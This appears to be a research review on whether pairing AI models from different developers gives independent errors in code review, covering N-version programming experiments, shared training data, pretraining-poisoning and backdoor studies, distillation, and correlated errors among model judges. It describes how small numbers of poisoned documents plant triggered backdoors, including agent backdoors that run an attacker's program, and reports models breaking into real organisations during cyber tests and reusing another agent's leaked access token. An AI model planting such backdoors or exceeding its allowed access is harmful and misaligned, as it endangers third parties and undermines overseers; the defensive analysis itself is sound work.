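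Many of the programs mistakenly calculated the circumcircle of three points, which passes through all three, instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. The circumcircle can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred halfway along the long side, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If a program must check whether the points fit inside a circle of radius 8, the correct result is yes, but these programs return no. The mistake is easy to make because the two circles are the same for any triangle without an obtuse angle.

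Using a different developer's tool helped a little. Two faulty programs from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 cases (65%), compared with 87 of 158 cases (55%) for two programs from different tools. Different tools do not always come from different developers, because Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, but the failures of programs from different companies' tools still clearly overlapped.

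The choice of tool mattered more than the mixture. The 11 Codex programs that passed the entry tests all completed the million inputs without a failure. Any three of them would have formed a trio with no failures, whereas a trio drawn from three different tools could fail 419 times. One task is weak evidence that OpenAI's models were better in general, and newer models have since replaced most of those in the experiment. A defender choosing models beforehand would not have known which tool would do best.

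### How much the vote helped

Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible trios of programs. The average number of failures fell by about two thirds, from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a trio. They call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of that improvement comes from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 combined. Without it, the average number of failures for a single program drops to about 173. If the failures follow the pattern described above, the average for a trio drops only to about 123, so voting removes 29% of failures instead of 66%.

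The failures were concentrated in a minority of trios, which the averages don't show. About 68% of trios never failed, and almost all of the others failed 419 times because two of their three programs had the same mistake. Voting therefore raised the chance of getting a system that never failed from 56% with a single program to about 68% with three. Voting among five programs would raise it only to about 73%.

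| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number predicted by independence | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures, single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, trio | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' on average, and fewer inputs made more than one of them fail. Yet voting cut the students' failures 19-fold and the agents' only threefold. The students' mistakes were more varied. Of the 1,255 inputs that made more than one student program fail, 551 affected only two, and none affected more than eight of the 27. Of the 429 inputs that made more than one agent program fail, 419 affected 18 of the 48. When more than a third of the programs share a mistake, a group of three will often include at least two that make it,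 which is enough for a majority.

The coincident-failure ratio is 3.7 for the agents and 9.9 for the students, which would suggest the opposite. But it is a poor basis for comparing them, because both the agent experiment and the 1986 student experiment included one very bad program. The agents' worst program failed so often that many of its failures would coincide with other programs' failures by chance, which raises the number of coincident failures expected under independence. Without that program, the expected number is about 31, the observed number is still 429, and the ratio rises to about 14.

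These results come from one specification and one attempt per configuration. A slightly different task might have produced no error shared by so many models, or several.

### A wider test on 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems. They avoided problems that nearly all models would solve or nearly all would fail. The models wrote in five languages, with three styles of instruction and five attempts for each combination. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, as an engineer would reject an obviously broken version before putting it to a vote.

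For each pair of faulty solutions, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each solution's failures were spread randomly across the tests. On ordinary inputs, the excess averaged 2.04 standard deviations and was statistically significant for 66% of pairs. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, it averaged 3.39 standard deviations and was significant for 72% of pairs. Edge cases are especially relevant to security because flaws such as buffer overflows often appear only when an input is larger than the programmer expected.

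Voting improved reliability modestly. Nogueira and colleagues define reliability as the share of solutions, or of votes, that pass every test for a problem. It averaged 0.88 for single solutions, 0.90 for votes among three and 0.91 for votes among five. To measure how much correlation reduced the gain from voting, they divided the actual gain by the gain that independent failures would have given. The ratio was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five, which implies that five independent versions would have reached roughly 0.95.

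Mixing models captured more of the possible gain from voting than mixing anything else. When all the versions came from one model, voting achieved 0.27 of that gain with three versions and 0.24 with five, compared with 0.44 for groups that included different models. In groups of three, all twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than with further attempts of their own. Changing the programming language had a smaller effect, and changing the instructions had hardly any. Asking one model to review code under several prompts is therefore unlikely to be a good substitute for using a second model.

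The best pairing for diversity was OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which captured 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, had a reliability of 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone had 0.98, and no combination beat the best single model. This favours Sha's view over Hatton's, at least for a defender who knows which model is best and has no reason to distrust it.

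The researchers also read about 650 faulty solutions to 15 of the problems and found that solutions with the same error can fail in different ways. One problem was to work out which values on a grid were connected. For this problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. A defender who saw only the failed tests would have thought these solutions quite diverse.

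Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, so their percentages may not hold for the models that defenders use now. Encouragingly, they found that the failures of stronger models had less in common with those of other models. They also describe contest problems as a best case for independence, because each is self-contained and has one clearly defined answer. Ambiguity in real projects would add shared misunderstandings. But large projects also give programmers more ways to differ, as Avizienis and his colleagues argued about the 1986 task, so failures in real software may not always be more correlated.

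### What carries over to security review

In these experiments, models from several companies read the same specification and confused the same two circles, which suggests that choosing models from different companies is not enough to make their mistakes different. The results still favour a second developer's model over a second run of the first, which agrees with the theory. The experiments don't measure how often two models will miss the same security flaw, because the models were writing programs, not reviewing them. A model that would confuse the circles when writing code might or might not notice the confusion when reading someone else's.

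Reviewers can act on a single objection, whereas voting requires a majority. The coding agents' results illustrate the benefit. Eighteen of the 48 programs (38%) had the mistake that caused the 419 joint failures. In 31% of trios, at least two programs had it, enough to outvote the third, but both programs had it in only 14% of pairs. Comparing two programs and investigating every difference would therefore have exposed this mistake more reliably than a majority vote among three.

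Bishop describes similar results from older work on testing. In one reactor-software project, engineers examined every discrepancy among three programs and found 31 of 33 faults. Two other experiments, which counted a fault as found only if a majority vote had exposed it, found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. The projects also used different programs, but Bishop thinks the stricter rule partly explains the lower detection rates.

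The experiments also relied on a fixed specification and a reference program that gave the right answers. Security reviewers seldom have either. A specification might ask for a program that opens whatever file a user names, without mentioning that users must not reach files outside their own folder. Three versions could all meet that specification, agree on every test and contain the same vulnerability. Bishop warns that a voting system can conform closely to the wrong specification, and suggests using diversity at a higher level, such as a separate protective system that works on a different principle.

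The largest difference is that nobody in these experiments chose inputs to cause a failure. The 419 inputs were about one in 2,400 of the random tests, which might be tolerable for an accidental fault. An attacker who knew about the circumcircle mistake could send three points in a nearly straight line every time. The share of trios that never failed in the million tests is therefore more relevant than the average number of failures. It was 68%, compared with 56% for single programs.

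None of the programs contained deliberate sabotage, so neither of the 2026 experiments tested whether voting protects against it. In principle, voting protects against one compromised version, because the other two would outvote a hidden backdoor on the input that triggers it. This works only if both of them handle that input correctly and the attacker has not compromised them too.

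## What models from different developers have in common

Two models with enough in common can be defeated by the same attack or misled by the same misunderstanding. Ghanem lists six things they may share to varying degrees: training data, lineage, training procedure and developer, tools and context, the method of verification, and the standard used for verification. He judges that choosing another developer changes the training procedure and part of the lineage, but that the training data usually still overlaps.

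| What the models may share | How it could defeat a cross-check | Does another developer's model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned from public code that reads input without limiting its length, and neither objects to it | Mostly not |
| Lineage | A malicious file disguised to fool one model also fools another that descends from it | Partly |
| Training procedure and developer | Both refuse to analyse the same piece of malware | Mostly, but developers may train similar refusals |
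| Tools and context | The software that passes code to both models cuts off long files before the flaw | No |
| Method of verification | Both judge code by reading it, and the flaw shows only when two requests arrive at once | No |
| Standard that the check applies | The specification itself permits the harmful behaviour | No |

### Insecure habits learned from public code

Models learn to program largely from code that people have published, including its mistakes. To see how similar the results are, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024), in *How secure is AI-generated Code*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers write about 331,000 short C programs. The prompts did not mention security. The researchers then checked the programs with ESBMC, a tool that searches mathematically for ways a program can misbehave. After they removed near-duplicates, ESBMC found a vulnerability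 in 62% of the programs and verified only 8% as secure. It could not reach a result for most of the others within the time limit.

Google's Gemma-7B did worst, with vulnerabilities in 67% of its programs, and Meta's Llama2-13B did best, with 51%. Even this gap may not be real, because the tool left 16% of Gemma's programs and 32% of Llama's undecided. If all the undecided programs were vulnerable, both models would have a rate of about 83%.

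The two most common mistakes were using a memory address without checking that it points to anything, which programmers call a NULL pointer dereference, and reading input with the function `scanf`, which can accept more data than the program has room for. Every model had the `scanf` mistake among its three most common, but each mistake's share of the violations varied much more between models. The `scanf` mistake made up 38% of the violations in GPT-3.5-turbo's code but only 9% in Llama2-13B's, while NULL pointers made up 26% of GPT-3.5-turbo's and 61% of Gemma's. Tihanyi and colleagues call the differences between models minor, which describes the kinds of mistakes better than their frequencies.

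The researchers attribute the common mistakes to unsafe examples in the training data. As indirect support, they found that the models used C keywords about as often as programmers do in real projects. But part of the similarity may come from ESBMC, the tool used to check the code. In one example, it reports a buffer overflow where a program that adds two numbers reads a whole number into an ordinary integer variable. Few programmers would call that a security hole, and any model that writes C in the usual way will produce such code.

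The nine models did not all write the same programs, so the results show that they make the same kinds of mistake but not that they go wrong on the same task. This limits the comparison's relevance to cross-checking, because joint failure depends on models going wrong on the same task.

Newer models still write insecure code. *Broken by Default* (2026) found vulnerabilities in an average of 55.8% of the programs that seven models wrote. It used a different method, so the two studies cannot show a trend. In a smaller experiment with 50 prompts, instructions to write securely lowered the rate by only four percentage points, so a defender is unlikely to eliminate insecure code through prompting.

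It is less clear that a model will also miss the flaws it tends to write when it reviews code, as Ghanem suspects. *Broken by Default* tested this by asking models to review 89 flaws that they had written themselves and that a solver had proved to be real. They identified 70. A model from another developer would be useful to the extent that it catches the other 19.

### Poisoned data that reaches several developers

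Shared public data also gives an attacker a way to reach several developers at once. Much of the web text used for training comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that anyone can download. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Outsiders cannot check how much commercial developers' training sets overlap unless the developers disclose it. Ghanem suggests that developers disclose this, and that researchers place harmless, distinctive text on public sites to see which models later reproduce what they learned from it.

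Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that a stranger adds to a web page would end up in a training set. They simulated adding comments to public comment sections instead of posting any. About 3.4% of pages had comments. Of the simulated comments, 72% remained after software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove junk. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3.

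An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included a few documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

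Poisoned training text can teach a model to do worse things than produce gibberish, and this behavior can survive later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the web text that models learn from first, then trained the models on clean data to work as agents that issue commands to a computer. When a trigger appeared, the agents could produce a command that would download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, did this at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts. The smallest, at 0.6 billion, did so on 13%. The poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

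A poisoning rate of 0.1% is far more text than Souly and colleagues used. But Hu and colleagues still saw some effect in the largest model at one part in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens (fragments of words). The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used contained about 420,000 tokens. The backdoor therefore started to appear at roughly the same amount of poisoned text in both experiments, although it worked much less reliably for the harmful command than for gibberish.

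The simulated attacker knew nothing about how the developer would train the model, and the attack did not depend on the developer's data mixture, later training or conversation format. This matters for cross-checking because if two developers collected the same poisoned pages, both models could learn to respond to the same trigger. The trigger can be ordinary text, such as a company's name in a file path, that may already be in the code both models review.

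This remains an inference, because none of these studies poisoned two developers' training runs with the same material or taught a model to overlook a flaw. Developers also filter their data differently, so poison that reaches one model may not reach the other. This difference offers less protection than it seems to if poisoning a model takes a small, fixed number of documents. If one developer's filter let through half as many poisoned documents as another's, the attacker would only need to place twice as many to reach both.

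Later training is a more serious obstacle, but the studies disagree about how it affects larger models. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one company over a rival. After clean instruction training, about 40% of the bias remained in their smallest model, but less than 15% remained in a model eleven times larger. Hu and colleagues, however, found that larger models kept the backdoor better. The results may differ because a general preference affects many ordinary answers, which gives later training many chances to correct it, whereas a backdoor shows only when its trigger appears. Even so, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

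This also appears to have happened outside the laboratory. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model. Users could then exploit the text to get past the model's safeguards. In a separate essay, Banerjee says that xAI's Grok 4 learned a similar weakness from posts on X full of the same researcher's prompts, apparently without anyone intending it. One person's writing thus affected models from a Chinese and an American developer, though through different websites.

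Banerjee considers the overall evidence mixed. The most widely cited attempt to influence models in bulk is Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles. Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles had entered training data and changed how models behave. A triggered backdoor seems easier to achieve than a broad change in a model's opinions, and it is also more useful to someone trying to get malicious code past reviewers.

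### Models trained on other models' answers

Two models may also be related without their users knowing. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but some have also distilled their competitors' models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk, the founder of the American company xAI, said in court that it had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models.

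A defender who paired an xAI model with an OpenAI model could not have learned of this link from the product descriptions. It became public because Musk had sued OpenAI, and the other case became public because Anthropic investigated its own accounts. Developers may have more such links that nobody has revealed.

How much a shared ancestor matters depends on what the student model learns from its teacher. If the teacher often describes a certain unsafe pattern as harmless, the student will probably learn to do so too. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) searched a small model distilled from GPT-3.5 for a more specific weakness, "natural backdoors", which are pieces of text that make a model give a particular wrong answer even though nobody planted them. It then tried them on GPT-3.5 itself. The study found that, in general, such triggers worked less well on other models than on the one where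 they were found. Distillation therefore seems to pass on some weaknesses without making the two models interchangeable.

Hidden traits appear to spread less easily between models from different companies. Banerjee describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers prompted a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. This worked only when both models came from the same base model, meaning the same weights before further training. So if a company distils a competitor's model into its own, separately trained one, its model should not pick up hidden preferences this way, though it can still pick up anything visible in the answers.

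The risk is greater when products are built on the same base model. Two security companies might each take the same freely available model, train it further and sell it under their own names. A defender who bought both products would have two suppliers but closely related models, and a backdoor in the original weights could survive in each. A simple precaution is to ask suppliers which base model they use, since the product name may not reveal it.

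### Refusals

Developers differ most in their training procedures, because each uses its own private data and methods to turn a base model into a finished product. Their models may still refuse similar requests, since developers want to prevent the same kinds of misuse. For example, if an analyst asks what a suspicious script does and the script contains working attack code, models from competing developers may both decline to analyse it.

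Anthropic and OpenAI both use classifiers, which are separate filters that can block work on cyberattacks. In 2026, testers switched these off to measure what the models could do. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did in those tests. Filters that strict could also block defenders' requests, which often resemble attackers' requests. Ghanem lists refusal habits among the things models may share but does not measure them, so it is unclear how often two developers' models refuse the same file.

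A refusal is easier to handle than a missed flaw because the defender can see it. The danger is that an automated system will treat a missing report as a clean result. Defenders can record refusals separately and send those files to a person or another tool, or they can ask developers for access with fewer restrictions.

### Shared tools and a shared test contractor

Defenders often run different models through the same software, which chooses the files to examine, adds instructions and collects the results. An error in this software affects every model. If it leaves out a configuration file that switches off password checks, none of the models can report the problem. Using a second developer's model doesn't fix this unless the defender also changes the software.

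Models can also affect one another through what they leave behind. OpenAI (2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests, its GPT-5.6 Sol model reused an access token (a digital key) that another developer's agent had left in public view. In a defensive system, one model's leftover notes or credentials could likewise mislead or expose the next model.

Developers also depend on some of the same outside companies. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and they traced most of these incidents to Irregular, a contractor that tests models before release.

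Anthropic was the first of Irregular's customers to disclose incidents in Irregular's test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. All six involved Irregular's environment. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did. OpenAI then named Irregular as the source of one of its own incidents and blamed a misconfiguration. Meta confirmed a third case to Fortune (2026) and, in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

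Irregular was not involved in every incident that summer. OpenAI treats the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as separate. The UK AI Security Institute's incident took place in the Institute's own test environment.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its customers' disclosures all concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. Engineers had invented a company name for it without realising that the name matched a real website. This mistake explains Anthropic's most serious incident, in which Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs, but not the other two, which Anthropic says happened in different scenarios. All three involved an open internet connection.

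Irregular says that models from different developers attacked a real website because they mistook it for part of the exercise. This was a common-mode failure, since the models had been misinformed about their situation in the same way and some of them made the same mistake. But it happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, so most runs with the same faulty setup ended without harm.

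The error was in the test environment, so it provides little evidence about whether these models would miss the same flaws in code. It matters more for how defenders choose models, because someone comparing models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta may rely on safety tests that the same contractor ran, and a mistake in those tests could make all three look safer than they are. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular also lists Google as a customer, although none of these statements reports an incident with Google's models.

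### Shared methods and specifications

Language models from different companies check code in broadly the same way, by reading it and judging whether it looks safe. Ghanem points out that disguises that fool one learned checker often fool others, and that adding more models does not change this. A program analyser or proof checker follows fixed rules, so it can fail differently, at least for the kinds of flaw it covers.

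Reviewers can also share a faulty specification, just as separately written programs can. If a hospital's specification lets all staff open any patient's record, models from two developers may both approve a program that shows a porter every record. One of the models might question the rule, but only the hospital can decide what it should be.

### Attacks and losses that affect one developer

A second developer's model offers much better protection when a failure starts inside one company. Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario set in 2028 in which foreign intelligence officers break into an AI company and learn how it filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned data that will pass the filters. The company's next coding model adds subtle flaws to American software, and nobody discovers them for nine months.

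In that scenario the poisoned data is public, so another developer might collect it too, although the attackers designed it to get past one company's filters. Other attacks would affect only one developer's model. Someone with access to the private data used in later training could plant a backdoor there, or an intruder could replace the finished model's weights with an altered copy just before customers use it. To compromise two developers' models in these ways, an attacker would have to get into both companies, which takes more effort and doubles the opportunities for someone to notice. The main exception is a supplier that serves both companies. Souly and colleagues note that developers often obtain data for later training from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

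Attackers might also give a model a hidden loyalty, which makes it work for them in many situations without a trigger. Banerjee thinks current models are not capable enough for this but considers it the most severe long-term threat. Here too, there is no reason to expect a model from another developer to share the loyalty unless the attacker has tampered with it as well.

The uncompromised model still has to detect the flaws the compromised one plants. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario these flaws are hard to spot, such as errors that appear only when two processes run in a certain order. If the uncompromised model missed 82% of them, the rate for hard flaws in the worked example earlier, any one flaw would probably go undetected. But if the compromised model planted ten, and the uncompromised model's chance of missing each was independent of the others, it would catch at least one about 86%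 of the time.

Catching one flaw would not necessarily expose the attack, because planted flaws can look like honest mistakes. The attackers in the scenario keep the number of flaws within the normal range for code written by AI. A defender would need to record which model wrote each flaw and look for patterns, such as flaws that cluster in one customer's code. Banerjee also doubts that the developer's tests would miss a backdoor active in all American software. A backdoor that responds only to an obscure phrase would be easier to hide, but it would affect fewer programs.

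A second developer also helps when a model becomes unavailable. An outage at one company need not affect another if they run on different cloud services. Governments can make a model unavailable too. Anthropic disabled a new model after a White House security directive, according to a headline carried in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the ruling still stood.

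A military supplier that used only Claude to review its code could be left without a reviewer after a decision like that. A supplier that already cross-checked Claude's work with another developer's model could continue its reviews, because it would have connected the second model to its systems and learned how well that model performs. It would then rely on a single model until it found a replacement for Claude.

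## How often models from different developers make the same mistakes

Models from different developers are trained on much of the same material, so they may make the same mistakes. Researchers have mostly used multiple-choice tests to measure how often this happens. These tests have answer keys, and hundreds of models have already taken them.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, each gets 70% right, and they give the same answer to 640. Chance alone would produce 520 matching answers. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 490 questions and both wrong on 90. If they picked at random among the three wrong options, they would choose the same one on 30 of those 90.

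Chance correction divides the excess over this figure by the largest excess possible:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.64 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.25

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. Without the correction for accuracy, accurate models would seem similar just because they often give the same correct answers. For example, two independent models that each get 90% right would agree on 81% of questions.

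*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this measure that takes into account the probability each model gives to each option. If one model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, the models count as agreeing about half the time instead of never. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

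Two models that choose independently can still often give the same wrong answer, because a question may have one wrong option that fits a common misunderstanding. The chance rate of one third assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options. If one option attracts three quarters of the wrong answers and the other two share the rest equally, the models will match 59% of the time when both are wrong.

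### How often wrong answers match

Kim and colleagues collected models' answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by test score. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. On Helm, where each question has four options, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than they would have at random.

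Choosing another company's model made little difference on HELM. The answers of two models with average accuracy matched about 60% of the time if the models came from different companies and about 62% if they came from the same one. Accuracy had a much larger effect. When both models scored one standard deviation above average, their answers matched about 13.5 percentage points more often.

Among the Hugging Face models, coming from the same company raised the rate at which two models made the same mistakes by about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Above-average accuracy in both models raised it by only 5. Models of similar size also made the same mistakes more often. These effects are easier to separate in the Hugging Face data than in the Helm data, because the Hugging Face models are open and their architecture is known. But the Helm models include more of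 the commercial products that a defender would be likely to buy.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same answer to 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related, so the overlap would surprise a buyer. A company using both would have had almost no protection against either one's mistakes.

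Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and found a correlation of about 0.65 between the differences for typical models from different companies. This probably overstates the shared error, because a mistake in the human rating shifts every model's difference in the same direction.

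The résumé ratings also suggest what happens when many models check the same cases. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some applicants presumably deserved to be rejected everywhere, so not all of the gap is error. Still, adding models raised the chance of getting past at least one of them much less than it would have if the models had chosen independently.

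### Finding pairs that differ more

If a model's developer is a poor guide to how much its errors will differ from other models' errors, a defender needs another way to choose models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose comparing how the models write. They had 38 models answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, then used a data-compression program to measure how similar the answers were.

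Compression programs shorten text by exploiting patterns that recur in it. If two answers have many patterns in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. With C for the compressed length and xy for the two answers joined together, the distance between answers x and y is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two answers take up 600 and 500 bytes when compressed separately and 700 bytes when compressed together, the distance between them is (700 − 500) ÷ 600, or 0.33. If they take up 1,050 bytes together, the distance is 0.92. Tieman and Markou repeated the comparison with the contents of each answer shuffled, to remove differences that came only from how often each model used particular characters.

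They then gave the models ten tests, including school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. For each of the 703 possible pairs, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, out of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. To correct for chance, they looked at which wrong answers the other 36 models gave to the same questions, so that a wrong answer common across the models would not make two of them look specially connected.

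Shared error, corrected for chance, averaged 0.167 among the pairs of models whose writing was most similar and 0.086, or 48% less, among the least similar pairs. Similarity in what the answers meant made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the pairs furthest apart. Two models can evidently give quite different opinions in conversation and still choose the same wrong answers in a test.

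The method needs only the models' ordinary output, so a defender could apply it to commercial models. But it is better at comparing groups of model pairs than at judging a single pair. After allowing for the models' accuracy and for differences in meaning, the correlation between writing distance and shared error was only −0.22. It was negative on all ten tests, but clearly different from zero on four. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether a team of dissimilar models performs better.

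Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance predicts. Part of this excess may come from questions that are hard for all the models. The chance correction allows for tempting wrong answers, but it treats each model as being as likely to be wrong on one question as on another, so these hard questions still raise the score.

### Do better models share more errors?

Kim and colleagues found that when models were wrong, the more accurate ones were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models gave more similar answers, even after accounting for the similarity expected from their accuracy alone. The trend was stronger among models trained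 to follow instructions, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

If the trend is real and continues, cross-checking will lose some of its value as models improve. But mistakes in a test's answer key could also produce such a trend. When the key lists a wrong answer to a question, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error. Better models make fewer real mistakes, so these false ones make up a growing share of the errors counted.

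The table shows the size of this effect if 3% of four-option questions have the wrong answer in the key and the models' real errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. With a perfect key, the match rate would always be 33% and chance-corrected agreement would always be 0.

| Questions each model really gets right | Match rate when the key marks both wrong | Chance-corrected agreement |
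|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 0.01 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 73% | 0.19 |

A few questions with wrong answer keys barely affect the measured agreement between mediocre models, but they can create most of the apparent agreement between excellent ones. Goel and colleagues chose tests on which the best models still had plenty of room to improve, so wrong keys probably explain little of the trend they found. Wrong keys are a bigger concern for Helm's easier questions and for any attempt to repeat the studies on old tests with the models of late 2026.

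Answer keys are wrong more often in some tests than in others. *The Shared Word* (2026) checked 532 answers that were marked wrong repeatedly across experiments with Dutch word puzzles, and found only three that the key should have accepted. By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, revised ambiguous or erroneous questions in one of its own tests in October 2026. It also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined version of 1,000 questions.

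Hard questions could also produce the trend. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60% of a set of four-option questions and guess at random on the rest. Each gets 70% right, and they give the same answer 70% of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement is (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or 0.375, even though they share no mistaken beliefs and are only guessing on the same questions.

Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend, but they call the analysis preliminary. In the analysis of 72 models described earlier, much of the correlation disappeared after an adjustment for difficulty, which suggests that difficulty could matter more. The way a test presents its options can matter too. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that the strongest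 pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. However, that pattern depended on one very small model, so it is unlikely to explain the trend among good models.

It isn't clear whether the trend has continued. Kim and Goel studied models from early 2025 or before. Tieman and Markou included newer ones, such as GPT-5.6, and confirmed that models still share errors, but they adjusted for accuracy and didn't test its effect. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that deviations in some models' responses remained strongly correlated, at 0.84 on average, after adjustment for the question, but it measured how far responses drifted rather than whether they were wrong. In the programming-contest experiment described earlier, stronger models' failures had less in common with those of other models.

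Better models can fail together less often even when their failures are more correlated. If two models each fail 30% of the time, and fail together twice as often as they would if their failures were independent, both fail in 18% of cases. If two better models each fail 5% of the time, and fail together ten times as often as independence would predict, both fail in only 2.5% of cases. The rise in correlation is still a reason to expect less benefit from adding a second excellent model to the first.

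### Reviewers that accept familiar mistakes

Shared errors are a particular problem when one model judges another's work. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the key for grading the other models. Each judge scored models less accurate than itself too high, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Models from the judge's own company often gained the most. Models more accurate than the judge lost marks, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

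In a more realistic test of judges, Goel and colleagues had nine models read 39 models' written answers to up to 8,707 questions and decide, without an answer key, whether each answer was right. The judges gave higher scores to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of these higher scores were deserved, because good judges resemble good models. Adjusting for the accuracy of the judged model reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

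In one case, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B was right 67% of the time. But Llama had done better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

The pattern also appeared between models from different families. Shared mistakes can explain it, even without reviewers favoring particular models or styles, because a reviewer tends to approve any patch that rests on a mistake it shares, whoever wrote the patch. Asking another developer's model to review a patch therefore reduces this bias only if the two models make different mistakes.

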